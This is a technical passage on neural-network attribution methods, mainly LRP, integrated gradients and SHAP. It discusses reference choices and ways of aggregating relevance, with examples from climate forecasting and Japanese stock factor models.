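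Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, use such a shift to argue against several attribution methods. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixels with values between 0 and 1, then made a second version for pixels between −1 and 0 by adjusting the first-layer biases. The two versions have the same weights, outputs and sensitivities, but gradient times input and LRP gave them different attributions. The researchers argue that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that transforming the inputs should not change the explanation if it does not affect the predictions. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift, which made the cat visible in the explanation of a digit.

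One reply is that the scores should change, because the shift changes the comparison being made. The original score of x1 compares the company with one whose x1 is zero, and the new score compares it with one whose x1 is 2. This reply is convincing for centring, where the new zero has a meaning, but not for the cat, which nobody would deliberately choose as a reference. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data could undo the shifts they tried, though not every possible transformation. Their argument still shows that LRP-0 scores depend on where the analyst put the zero of each input as well as on the network's predictions, so a chart of these scores cannot be interpreted without knowing where those zeros are.

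### Methods with an explicit reference

Other attribution methods require the analyst to choose the reference, which the literature often calls a baseline. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input x̃ to the actual input x and averages the sensitivities along the way:

R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i between x̃ and x)

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It switches inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, and scores each input by the resulting change in the forecast, averaged over all possible orders. With either method, the scores sum to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast, apart from numerical approximation error.

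For the company with inputs (2, 1, 1) and a forecast of 2, three references give the following scores for x1, x2 and x3:

| Reference input | Forecast there | Difference | Integrated gradients | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2, 3, −3 | 1.83, 2.33, −2.17 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, −3 | 0, 3, −3 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 6 | −4 | 1.33, −5.33, 0 | 1.50, −5.50, 0 |

The first two rows of integrated gradients match the LRP-0 scores before and after the shift. The last row uses another real company as the reference. x2 now has a large negative score because its value of 1 is above zero but below the other company's 3, while x3 has no relevance because its value is the same for both companies. In this example, changing the reference affects the scores far more than changing the method.

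Mamalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found the same with a climate network, and argue that attribution is an ill-defined task until someone specifies the baseline. The network estimated the global mean temperature, averaged over many climate simulations, from a map of one year's temperatures. Higgs and colleagues summarise what happened when the team explained its estimate for 2022 with three baselines:

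- With a baseline of zero, the question was why the network predicted 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C. The relevance covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics, which reflects where the Earth is warm.
- With the average map for 1850–1880, the question was why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. Land and the mid-latitude oceans stood out.
- With the map for 2025, the question was why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler than that year. The scores were small and did not highlight the El Niño region.

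All three maps describe the same network and the same estimate. Someone interested in global warming would want the second map, and could easily misread the first as answering the same question. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline.

An explicit baseline shows what a relevance of zero is measured from, but the baseline still has to be sensible. Higgs and colleagues suggest the normal conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). They also point out that the straight line between two realistic weather states can pass through physically unrealistic ones.

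### A reference for every neuron

The other LRP rules have references too, but these differ from neuron to neuron. Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017, derives the rules from such references. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at some point plus a term for each input, which is the slope times the input's distance from that point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, these terms account for its whole value, and each term can serve as the score of its input.

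Finding a good root point for a whole deep network is difficult, so the theory expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that the neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant positive factor. It then moves the neuron's inputs from their actual values in some direction until the neuron's sum reaches zero. With v_i for the movement of input i, the score is:

R_i = (w_i·v_i / Σ_k w_k·v_k) · R

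The direction determines the rule. The first hidden neuron of the original running example has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1) and, under LRP-0 at the output, a relevance of 4:

| Rule | How the inputs move | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | All shrink in proportion | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 2, −2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | Those with positive weights shrink twice as fast | (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 3.2, 1.6, −0.8 |
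| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | Only the positive contributors shrink | (0.67, 0.33, 1) | 2.67, 1.33, 0 |
| w²-rule | By the shortest route | (1.33, 0.33, 1.67) | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |

The alpha 1, beta 0 rule leaves x3 at its actual value, so x3 gets no relevance. The second hidden neuron has different root points, for example (1.33, 1.67, 0.33) under the w²-rule. No single company is the reference for the final scores, so it would be wrong to caption a chart of them "compared with the average company", even if the inputs are standardised.

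Supporters of LRP have cited this theory as a reason to trust its explanations. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify that trust. They first prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, plus whatever relevance remains at the root point. This is close to gradient times input, although the theory was supposed to provide something more stable than the gradient.

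If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on how they move. The theory barely restricts that movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

Their other objection is that the propagation rules do not check whether the expansion is exact. For a ReLU network, it is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the same linear formula holds at both points and everywhere along some path between them. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network. Under LRP-gamma with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for being in the same region. About 14 per cent had exactly the same network output as the input, so they could not explain how that output arose.

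The network was untrained and had random weights, so these percentages are weak evidence about a typical forecaster. But one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points. The assumption of a positive factor also fails in many forecasters. In the running example, the second hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and a relevance of −2. The formula still works because the factor cancels, but the original argument did not cover this case. A rule may still give useful scores, but tests are needed to show that it does.

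### Measuring from a chosen forecast

Toms and colleagues doubted that their positive-only rules suited continuous forecasts and called for a version of LRP designed for regression, the prediction of quantities. In the meantime, they suggested dividing the output range into categories, which restores a boundary to measure from. The disadvantage is that a classifier only has to place each case on the correct side of the boundary. In the auction, P and P²/1,000 exceed 1,000 at exactly the same prices P. But at a price of 1,100, P exceeds the boundary by 100 and P²/1,000 exceeds it by 210, so scores based on P²/1,000 would misstate what the bidders contributed.

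Letzgus and colleagues keep the continuous forecast f(x) and subtract a reference value ỹ that the user chooses:

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

Subtracting ỹ from the output bias, the obvious way to build this into the network, does not change the explanation. With ỹ = 1 in the running example, LRP-0 still gives the inputs 2, 3 and −3, and gives the output bias −1. Dividing the relevance among the inputs alone would halve their scores to 1, 1.5 and −1.5 but keep the same proportions.

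Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to retrain a copy of the network to predict g(x) for a relevant range of values. However, the copy may rely on different patterns from the original, which could hide the original's faults. The other is to restructure the last layers without changing what the network computes. This method subtracts a reference activation from each neuron in the last hidden layer, with the reference activations chosen so that their contributions sum to ỹ. It subtracts the most from the neurons with the largest activations, which tend to represent coarse effects. It then rewrites each shifted neuron as a combination of ordinary ReLUs.

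The auction can be written as a network with one neuron for the sum of the bids and two for their difference, one in each direction. For bids of 1,100 and 900, the sum neuron contributes 1,000 to the price and one difference neuron contributes 100. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule then gives the bidders 650 and 450. After restructuring with a reference price of 1,000, the sum neuron and that difference neuron contribute 50 each, and the same rule divides the gain of 100 into 77.5 and 22.5. This is closer to the intended 100 and 0 but still differs from it. Under LRP-0, restructuring would not change the inputs' scores, because they equal gradient times input and the gradient has not changed.

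Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five small datasets, using LRP-gamma in the first layer and Shapley values as the standard. Compared with rescaling the original scores, restructuring reduced the mean squared error by more than 22 per cent and retraining reduced it by 17 per cent. On the Boston house-price data, retraining reduced it by only 3 per cent. Agreement with Shapley values is a reasonable criterion, although Shapley values are themselves an attribution method. The tests also covered only references between zero and the forecast.

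In a network that estimates age from photographs, restructuring gave more specific explanations when the reference age was close to the estimate. For a 96-year-old, relevance was positive across the whole face when the reference age was 10, but mainly around the eyes when it was 80.

### Which output to explain

Many forecasting networks predict the probability of an event by computing a score and converting it with the logistic sigmoid or, for several categories, the softmax. Toms and colleagues explain the score rather than the probability because the score is an unscaled measure of the network's confidence. Letzgus and colleagues recommend the same for classifiers.

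Suppose the output of 2 in the original running example is such a score. The sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.88. Applying LRP-0 to the probability gives the inputs 0.88, 1.32 and −1.32, which sum to 0.88. But an all-zero input has a score of zero and therefore a probability of 0.5, so the difference from that reference is 0.38. Integrated gradients with this reference gives 0.38, 0.57 and −0.57. For the score itself, both methods give 2, 3 and −3.

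Explaining the score has a drawback for rare events because a score of zero means a probability of 50 per cent, which is far above their usual rate. If an event usually happens 5 per cent of the time, a forecast of 20 per cent is four times the usual risk, but its score is −1.39 and the total relevance, including the biases, is negative. The usual 5 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.94. The forecast's score is 1.56 higher than that, and this difference is the amount to divide to explain why the risk is unusually high.

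With a softmax, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the categories' scores. An input that raises every score equally can therefore receive relevance when one category's score is explained, even though it doesn't affect any probability. Explaining the difference between two scores instead of a single score avoids this problem.

A forecasting model may also have many outputs, such as returns over several horizons or temperatures at thousands of places. Higgs and colleagues note that most explanation methods need a single number to explain, which can be one output or a combination such as a sum or mean. Explaining one combination takes much less computation than explaining thousands of outputs separately, but it can hide how an input affects individual outputs. If momentum adds 2 points to next month's forecast return and takes 2 points off the forecast for the month after,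 LRP-0 gives it a relevance of zero for the sum of the two forecasts and 4 for the first minus the second.

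## Signed, positive and absolute relevance

At x = (2, 1, 1), LRP-0 gives the inputs of the original running example scores of 2, 3 and −3. An analyst can plot these as signed, positive or absolute relevance. Signed relevance, R, is how far an input moved the forecast and in which direction. Positive relevance, max(R, 0), is how far an input raised the forecast. It replaces negative scores with zero, so an input that lowered the forecast gets the same score as one that had no effect. Absolute relevance, |R|, is the size of an input's contribution without its direction, so the second and third inputs both score 3.

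| Quantity | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Shares of the sum, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, R | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 | 100, 150, −150 |
| Positive, max(R, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 40, 60, 0 |
| Absolute, \|R\| | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 25, 37.5, 37.5 |

The input x3 does not appear in a chart of positive relevance but ties for first in a chart of absolute relevance. The score of x1 is 2 in every row, which is 100 per cent of the signed sum, 40 per cent of the positive sum and 25 per cent of the absolute sum. A bar labelled "25 per cent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sum the analyst divided by.

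### How the three quantities are related

Positive relevance is half the sum of absolute and signed relevance:

max(R, 0) = (|R| + R) / 2

If R is positive, |R| equals R and the right-hand side is R. If R is negative, the two terms cancel and leave zero. The same relation holds for sums and averages over any set of scores, so the total of 5 in the table is (8 + 2)/2. The amount by which inputs lowered the forecast is (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

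Any two of the quantities therefore determine the third, as long as all three come from the same individual scores. Percentages are not enough, because each set has its own denominator. A study of heatwave forecasts, described in the next section, plots both signed and positive means.

### Measuring cancellation

Only signed relevance sums to the forecast, apart from what biases and stabilising terms absorb. The positive and absolute sums are at least as large, and the gap shows how much the inputs offset one another. A simple measure of this is the size of the net sum divided by the absolute sum:

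|Σ R| / Σ |R|

The ratio is 1 if all the inputs push in the same direction and close to 0 if they almost cancel. In the running example it is 2/8 = 0.25. For x = (1, 3, 1), with scores of 2, 6 and −2, it is 0.6. Another company could have the same forecast of 2 per cent as the running example, but with scores of 1, 1 and 0 and a ratio of 1. A chart of the forecasts alone would not show that the inputs conflict for one company and not for the other.

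Signed percentages become hard to use when the ratio is low. Scores of 2, 1.1 and −3 sum to 0.1, so the signed shares are 2,000, 1,100 and −3,000 per cent. When the forecast is negative, each share also has the opposite sign to its score. For x = (1, 1, 3), the scores are −1, 1 and −3 and the forecast is −3, so the shares are 33, −33 and 100 per cent, and the only input with a negative share is the one that raised the forecast. Signed relevance is easier to read in the units of the forecast.

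The ratio depends on the propagation rule as well as the network. For the same forecast of 2, it is 0.16 under LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, 0.25 under LRP-0, 0.56 under LRP-gamma with γ = 1, and 1 under LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0. Comparing the ratios of two forecasts makes sense only if both were computed with the same rule.

Some cancellation happens inside the network, before an input has a score. For example, x1 receives shares of 4 and −2 through the two hidden neurons. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) describes the same problem in image networks, where parts of an object can receive large positive and large negative relevance that cancel when added. It proposes a different method that propagates absolute contributions. In the running example, adding the sizes of the two shares for each input gives 6, 3 and 3, so x1 has half the total, although its absolute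 relevance is the smallest of the three. Absolute relevance measures the size of an input's net contribution, which can be small because the input's strong positive and negative effects cancel.

### The order of clipping, grouping and averaging

Most published charts combine scores over cases, over related inputs, or both. Signed scores can be added and averaged in any order without changing the result. With absolute values or clipping (setting negative scores to zero), the result can depend on whether the step is applied before or after the scores are combined.

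Suppose momentum has a relevance score of +3 for one company and −3 for another. The signed average is 0, and it stays 0 if the analyst then clips negative values to zero or takes the absolute value. Clipping each score before averaging gives 1.5, and taking each score's absolute value before averaging gives 3. "Average positive relevance" could therefore mean either 0 or 1.5, depending on whether the analyst clips after or before averaging.

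The same choice arises with groups of inputs. Suppose a forecaster uses this month's and last month's value of an interest rate, and the two lags score +5 and −4:

| Quantity for the group | Add the lags first | Clip or take sizes first |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 1 | 5 |
| Absolute | 1 | 9 |

Next to another input that scores +2, the interest rate ranks second if the analyst adds the lags first and a clear first otherwise.

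Adding the signed scores before taking the absolute value is often the better choice for lags of one variable, because the sum of absolute scores depends on how the analyst coded the inputs. Suppose two lags, a and b, both equal 1 and the forecast is 5a − 4b. Their scores are 5 and −4, so the absolute total is 9. Rewriting the formula as a + 4(a − b) makes the inputs the current level and the change since last month, which score 1 and 0. The absolute total falls to 1, while the forecast and the signed total stay the same. Taking absolute values first makes sense when the analyst wants to know whether the network uses the separate lags at all.

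Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use two scores to decide which parts of a dataset to keep. The first is the absolute value of an input's average attribution, which favours inputs that act in a consistent direction. The second is the average of its absolute attributions, which favours inputs with large attributions of either sign. They keep only the inputs that pass a cut-off on both scores. When they select whole channels, such as the readings of one sensor, they first average the signed attributions over time, so opposite effects at different times cancel before either score is calculated.

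With this selection, they removed 80 to 90 per cent of the data in real classification tasks and kept the accuracy comparable. They used ablation and Shapley values rather than LRP, and requiring a consistent direction would be risky in many forecasting models. For example, in a linear model with standardised inputs, each input averages zero over all cases, so its LRP-0 score also averages zero, however large its weight. The average absolute score still grows with the size of the weight.

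Averaging can also lose information about direction that a single explanation contains. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for features inside a language model, calculated for individual sentences, with scores averaged over many sentences. On 100 sentences, the individual scores better matched the direction in which the output moved when the researchers switched a feature off. They were no better at ranking features by the size of their effect once the comparison included only features active in that sentence.

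The result also depends on whether scores are converted to shares before or after averaging. *Regional Explanations* (2026) divides each absolute score by the absolute sum for that case, which puts all scores between 0 and 1 and gives every case equal weight in a later average. Suppose two inputs have absolute scores of 8 and 2 in one case and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The first input's share is 80 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, or 45 per cent on average. Adding the scores before dividing gives it 74 per cent, because the case with larger scores has more weight.

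A group can also have a large share simply because it contains many inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) corrects for this when it measures the attribution on an image's watermark. It adds the absolute scores of the watermark's pixels over the three colour channels, divides by the total for the image, and adjusts for the number of pixels. A result of 2 means that watermark pixels receive, on average, twice as much absolute attribution as the average pixel in the image.

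The correction would also be useful in finance. Nakagawa and colleagues average scores over the stocks in a portfolio, sum them by factor and show them as percentages. Quality and value together account for more than half of the contribution, both for the stock with the highest forecast and for the top fifth of stocks by forecast. But these two factors have four inputs each, together about half of all the inputs, so they would account for about half of the total even if every input contributed equally. The researchers stress that company size contributes little, but it has only two inputs.

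When a network has several outputs, relevance scores can also be grouped across them. In most of their charts, Higgs and colleagues sum absolute scores over the three outputs of their Lorenz-63 network. Under SHAP, the input y has the highest total, but the total doesn't show that most of y's relevance comes from the forecast of z. They examined the separate signed scores before deciding that the summary was acceptable, and they recommend that other researchers use the same check to justify dropping signs, averaging or grouping.

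### Clipping and the alpha 1, beta 0 rule

A chart with no negative bars can come from clipping the final LRP-0 scores at zero or from using the alpha 1, beta 0 rule. The results differ because clipping removes only inputs whose final score is negative, after positive and negative contributions have offset each other inside the network. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule discards negative contributions at every layer, so an input's negative contribution through one neuron never reduces its positive contribution through another.

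In the running example, clipping puts x2 first, whereas alpha 1, beta 0 puts x1 first.

The rule can even give positive relevance to an input that lowers the forecast. If the output of the running example is instead 2·h1 − 3·h2 and x = (2, 2, 1), then h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so the forecast is 3.

| Procedure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −2 | 10 | −5 | 3 |
| LRP-0, then clip | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
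| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Here x1 adds 4 points through the first hidden neuron and subtracts 6 through the second. The alpha-1, beta-0 rule leaves out the second neuron because it lowers the forecast, and divides the 3 points equally between x1 and x2.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, found this mixing of signs in a climate network trained on artificial data, for which they knew each input's true contribution. In one case with a positive forecast, ocean temperatures across the Atlantic lowered the true value, but the alpha 1, beta 0 rule gave them positive relevance. Over 100,000 test cases, the rule's scores matched the absolute values of the true contributions better than they matched the true contributions with negative values set to zero, although its name and formula would suggest the opposite.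 But they matched the absolute values less closely than LRP-0's scores matched the signed contributions.

The problem did not occur when Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model. Each input of a linear model has only one route to the output, so no positive contribution from the same input can mask a negative one. For a positive forecast without a constant term, alpha 1, beta 0 therefore gives the same shares as clipping. The two can differ when the model has a hidden layer.

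Every score under alpha 1, beta 0 is zero or has the same sign as the forecast, because the rule only multiplies relevance by positive fractions. For x = (2, 1, 2) in the original example, the forecast is −1 and LRP-0 gives scores of 2, 3 and −6. Alpha 1, beta 0 gives −0.67, −0.33 and 0, so the two inputs that raised the forecast have negative scores and the one that lowered it has a score of zero. Setting negative scores to zero would therefore leave an empty chart. Higgs and colleagues advise against the rule when the forecast can be positive or negative. They find it more acceptable in a study that estimated radar reflectivity, where the output could not be negative and the researchers cared mainly about extreme values.

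### Ranking inputs with and without their signs

Whether to rank inputs by signed or absolute scores is partly an empirical question. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested both on image classifiers. Their variant, relative LRP, divides by the number of inputs to a neuron rather than by sums that can be small. They kept the highest-ranked inputs in each image, up to a given percentage, set the rest to zero, and measured how often the network still recognised the image. Ranking from the highest signed score down is the same as ranking by positive relevance until the positive scores run out.

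On handwritten digits, accuracy under the signed ranking rose quickly and then fell as the kept share grew from about 20 to 80 per cent of the pixels. The researchers took this as a sign that pixels with negative scores also matter. When they ranked by absolute score, the top 5 per cent of pixels were enough for more than 98 per cent accuracy on every digit, although at very small percentages this ranking did worse than the signed one. These tests used only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

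The other main comparison used a larger network that distinguished cats from dogs with 98 per cent accuracy. When only the top 15 per cent of inputs by signed score were kept, accuracy was 0.81 with relative LRP and 0.62 with the best of the other LRP rules. Ranking by absolute score again gave lower accuracy when few inputs were kept, although the selected pixels lay more closely on or around the animal. Nyiri and Gibaru explain that the absolute ranking keeps some inputs that lower the score of the correct category. They show its accuracies only as curves, so the exact loss is unclear. Summing the scores of each pixel's three colour channels before taking absolute values made little difference.

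This test favours signed rankings at small percentages because keeping the evidence for a category easily gets the network to choose it. A forecast of a quantity also has to be the right size. In the original running example, the forecast is 2. Keeping the two inputs with positive scores and setting x3 to zero changes it to 5, while keeping only x2 and x3, which have the largest absolute scores, changes it to 0. The positive ranking preserves the sign of the forecast but has the larger error.

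Other image studies also reach different conclusions depending on the test. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) finds that signed scores beat unsigned ones on three datasets when the network's training data included perturbed images. The test compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first, so methods score better if they separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead tests attributions on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that forces a particular label. Taking absolute values improved all three gradient-based methods on every dataset tested, while the better choice varied for other methods. Locating a trigger does not require knowing whether each pixel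 counts for or against the label. All of these experiments used classifiers, and none establishes which ranking is best for a forecaster of returns or temperatures.

### Choosing a quantity and labelling the chart

Signed relevance is the natural choice for explaining the level of a forecast, because its bars add up to that level. A client who asks why a share has a forecast of 2 per cent needs to see the −3 as well as the 2 and the 3. Signed relevance is also the safest to store, since an analyst can calculate positive and absolute relevance from the individual signed scores but cannot recover a sign after discarding it.

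Positive relevance suits a narrower question, such as which conditions pushed up the forecast of a flood or a heatwave. It should appear with the negative total or the signed scores, because negative relevance elsewhere can outweigh even a large positive score. In the running example, positive relevance totals 5 points, although the forecast is only 2 points.

Absolute relevance is useful for deciding which inputs to check more closely. An error in the data for x3 could matter as much as an error in x2, although one lowers the forecast and the other raises it. Absolute scores are less suitable for comparing explanation methods, because dropping the signs can make methods that measure different things look more alike. Higgs and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivities and the scores of gradient times input and LRP when they kept the signs, but correlations of up to 0.35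 when they compared only sizes.

The label has to state the quantity, the propagation rule, the unit or denominator, and the order of the steps. "Feature importance (LRP), per cent" shows only that the method was some form of LRP. A usable caption would be: "Mean positive relevance in percentage points, LRP-0, 200 companies. Relevance was summed over lags within each company, negative sums were set to zero, and the results were then averaged over companies. Dots show mean signed relevance."

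## Averaging relevance over high-forecast cases

An investor buys the shares with the highest forecasts, and a weather service issues a warning when the forecast risk is high. Both may want to know which inputs generally contribute to high forecasts. The usual method is to average relevance over the high-forecast cases, meaning those with a forecast above a chosen threshold or in the top quantile, regardless of the actual outcome.

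### The procedure

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as the top fifth of this month's forecasts.
2. Compute the relevance of every input for each selected case, using the same propagation rule throughout.
3. Decide whether to normalise the scores of each case, for example by dividing them by the largest one.
4. Average each input's scores over the selected cases.
5. Add up the averages of related inputs, such as several measures of how cheap a share is.

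Without normalisation, the average signed scores sum to the average forecast of the selected cases, apart from what biases and stabilising terms absorb. The chart then explains that average, and cases with larger scores influence the chart more. Normalising each case's scores before averaging, as Toms and colleagues did for their El Niño maps, gives the cases similar weight, but the result is no longer in the units of the forecast.

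### What selection does in a linear forecaster

A linear forecaster shows how selecting high-forecast cases affects the scores. Its forecast is f = Σ w_i·x_i, and its inputs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The LRP-0 score of each input is R_i = w_i·x_i. Over all cases, each input averages zero, so each signed score does too.

Among cases with a forecast of t, the inputs no longer average zero. For normal variables, the mean of x_i rises in a straight line with t, and the slope is the covariance of x_i with the forecast divided by the variance of the forecast. The covariance is w_i, because x_i is independent of the other inputs, and the variance is Σ w_k². Therefore:

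mean of x_i at forecast t = t · w_i / Σ w_k²

mean of R_i at forecast t = t · w_i² / Σ w_k²

With weights of 2 and 1, the inputs receive 80 and 20 per cent of the forecast. For the top fifth of cases, t is the mean forecast, 3.13.

| Cases and quantity | Mean forecast | x1 | x2 | Shares, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, signed | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| All cases, absolute | 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 67, 33 |
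| Top fifth, signed | 3.13 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 80, 20 |
| Bottom fifth, signed | −3.13 | −2.50 | −0.63 | 80, 20 |

The weight of x1 counts twice in the top fifth. It makes each unit of x1 add more to the forecast, and it makes high values of x1 more common among the selected cases, where x1 averages 1.25 and x2 only 0.63. Mean absolute relevance over all cases includes the weight only once, so it divides 67 to 33 instead of 80 to 20. Both divisions are correct. The 80 and 20 per cent are also each input's share of the variance in forecasts, so in this model the selected average adds nothing to what a variance calculation would provide.

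The shares are the same for any threshold. In the top tenth of forecasts, the mean forecast is 3.92, and both scores grow in proportion to it. If the shares in a real chart change as the analyst raises the threshold, the forecaster may be nonlinear, or its inputs may not be normal or may not average zero.

The average scores for the bottom fifth are those for the top fifth with the signs reversed, so a chart in percentages would look the same for both. A comparison group also helps identify inputs that add about the same amount to every forecast. Suppose the forecaster has a third input that is always close to 3 and has a weight of 1. It adds about 3 points to every forecast, so it would have the longest bar in the top fifth, although it does nothing to distinguish high forecasts from low ones. Subtracting the average over all cases leaves scores of 2.50, 0.63 and 0, and subtracting the average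 over the bottom fifth leaves 5.01, 1.25 and 0. Centring the third input would also remove its bar here. In a network with hidden layers, however, an input that averages zero can still have a nonzero average score, so centring does not replace the comparison.

At a forecast of exactly 3, x2 has a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so it lowers the forecast in about a quarter of the cases. Setting those negative scores to zero before averaging would change the shares from 80 and 20 per cent to 77 and 23, and using their absolute values instead would give 73 and 27.

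### Selecting by forecast or by outcome

An analyst could instead select the companies that went on to earn high returns, or the days on which a heatwave occurred. The average relevance then depends on how the inputs affect the actual outcome as well as on the forecaster's weights. Suppose the outcome is v1·x1 + v2·x2 plus random noise. Among cases with a given outcome, the mean of x_i is proportional to v_i, so its mean relevance is proportional to w_i·v_i. If the forecaster's weights are 2 and 1 but the true weights are 1 and 2, the two inputs have equal mean relevance. If x2 has no effect on the outcome, its mean relevance is zero even though it affects every forecast, so selecting by outcome can hide an input that the forecaster uses by mistake.

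Many studies keep only the cases in which the forecast was high and correct. This gives reliable patterns a larger share of the sample. Suppose 50 high forecasts come from a pattern that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 50 from one that is right half the time. Dropping the wrong forecasts leaves 45 and 25 cases, so the more reliable pattern's share rises from 50 to 64 per cent. A scientist looking for sources of predictability may want this, but someone auditing the forecaster needs the wrong forecasts too, because clients and the public have to act on high forecasts before they know which are correct.

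### Factor models of Japanese stocks

Nakagawa and colleagues selected by forecast alone in their deep factor model. They trained networks to predict next month's return for the companies in TOPIX, an index of the Tokyo Stock Exchange that had 1,948 members in March 2016. The inputs are company measures that they call descriptors, in five groups called factors. They give the number of descriptors as 17 but list 16:

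| Factor | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Risk | Volatility over 60 months, sensitivity to the market, skewness of returns |
| Quality | Return on equity, return on assets, accruals, leverage |
| Momentum | Returns over the past month, the past 60 months, and the past 12 months without the latest |
| Value | Sales, earnings, net assets and operating cash flow, each divided by market value |
| Size | Market value, illiquidity |

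The researchers trained each model on the latest 60 months of data, made a forecast for the next month, then moved forward a month and trained again. This gave 120 rounds of forecasts from April 2006 to March 2016. To measure profitability, they simulated buying the top fifth of stocks by forecast and selling the bottom fifth. The Sharpe ratio in the table is that strategy's annual return divided by its volatility.

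| Model | Mean absolute error | Annual return, per cent | Volatility, per cent | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with three hidden layers | 0.0663 | 10.81 | 7.65 | 1.41 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 0.0669 | 10.31 | 6.86 | 1.50 |
| Linear regression | 0.0679 | 8.17 | 8.20 | 1.00 |

Two other machine-learning methods, support vector regression and a random forest, did worse than the linear model on both error and Sharpe ratio. The networks' errors were only 1.5 to 2.4 per cent lower than the linear model's. The difference in Sharpe ratio is larger but less certain. If monthly returns are independent, a ratio of this size measured over ten years has a standard error of about 0.3. The strategies' returns probably rise and fall together, which would make the difference between their ratios more certain than two independent errors of 0.3 suggest, but Nakagawa and colleagues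 give no confidence interval for it. They conclude that the relation between factors and returns is nonlinear, and the results are consistent with that.

They then applied LRP to the six-layer network for a single date, February 2016, and averaged the scores over the top fifth of stocks, which would be about 390 companies. Quality and value received more than half of the total relevance, but they also contain half of the descriptors, so only the average score per descriptor could show whether the network favours them.

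The paper does not specify whether the percentages in its chart are computed from signed, positive or absolute scores. The printed formula omits the biases from its denominators, so the descriptors receive the relevance that would have gone to the biases.

With about 390 stocks, chance differences between companies should have little effect on the averages. The choice of date could matter a lot, because the researchers trained a new network every month and the chart describes one of 120 networks in one state of the market. They also show no chart for the bottom fifth, although the simulated strategy sells those stocks and earns part of its return from them. A reader therefore cannot tell which factors separate the stocks the strategy buys from the ones it sells.

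To support the LRP results, Nakagawa and colleagues correlated each descriptor with the forecast within the top fifth and averaged the correlations by factor. The average Spearman rank correlations were 0.24 for momentum, 0.22 for quality, 0.14 for both risk and size, and 0.08 for value. Value has a larger LRP share than size but a smaller correlation. They infer that without LRP "we could misinterpret the return factors".

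That inference is too strong, because the correlations only measure how well each factor separates higher from lower forecasts within the top fifth. If every selected company were equally cheap, value could add a full point to each forecast and still show no correlation with it. Selecting the top fifth also weakens correlations by narrowing the range of forecasts. In the linear forecaster above, the correlations of x1 and x2 with the forecast are 0.89 and 0.45 over all cases, but 0.68 and 0.23 in the top fifth.

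Another difference is that the LRP chart adds up the relevance scores of the descriptors in each factor, whereas the correlation table averages their correlations. If one quality descriptor has a correlation of +0.4 and another has −0.4, their average is zero, even though both may be related to high forecasts. A fairer comparison would use each descriptor separately and calculate the correlations over all stocks.

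*Deep Recurrent Factor Model*, the recurrent version from 2019, gives a different ranking. It uses the same 16 descriptors, measured at five dates three months apart, for the 500 large and medium-sized companies in the TOPIX500 index. In March 2015, value contributed most to the top fifth, followed by size, quality, risk and momentum. Value and size together accounted for more than half of the total contribution but have only six of the 16 descriptors, so the number of inputs does not explain their lead. Size ranks above quality with half as many descriptors, so its average score per descriptor is more than twice as high.

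The recurrent design is probably not why size moved up. The 2019 paper also charts a feed-forward network and a linear model, and the order is almost the same in all three. The two papers differ in companies, date and training details, and each chart covers only one month. The 2018 finding that size contributes little is therefore evidence about only one network on one date.

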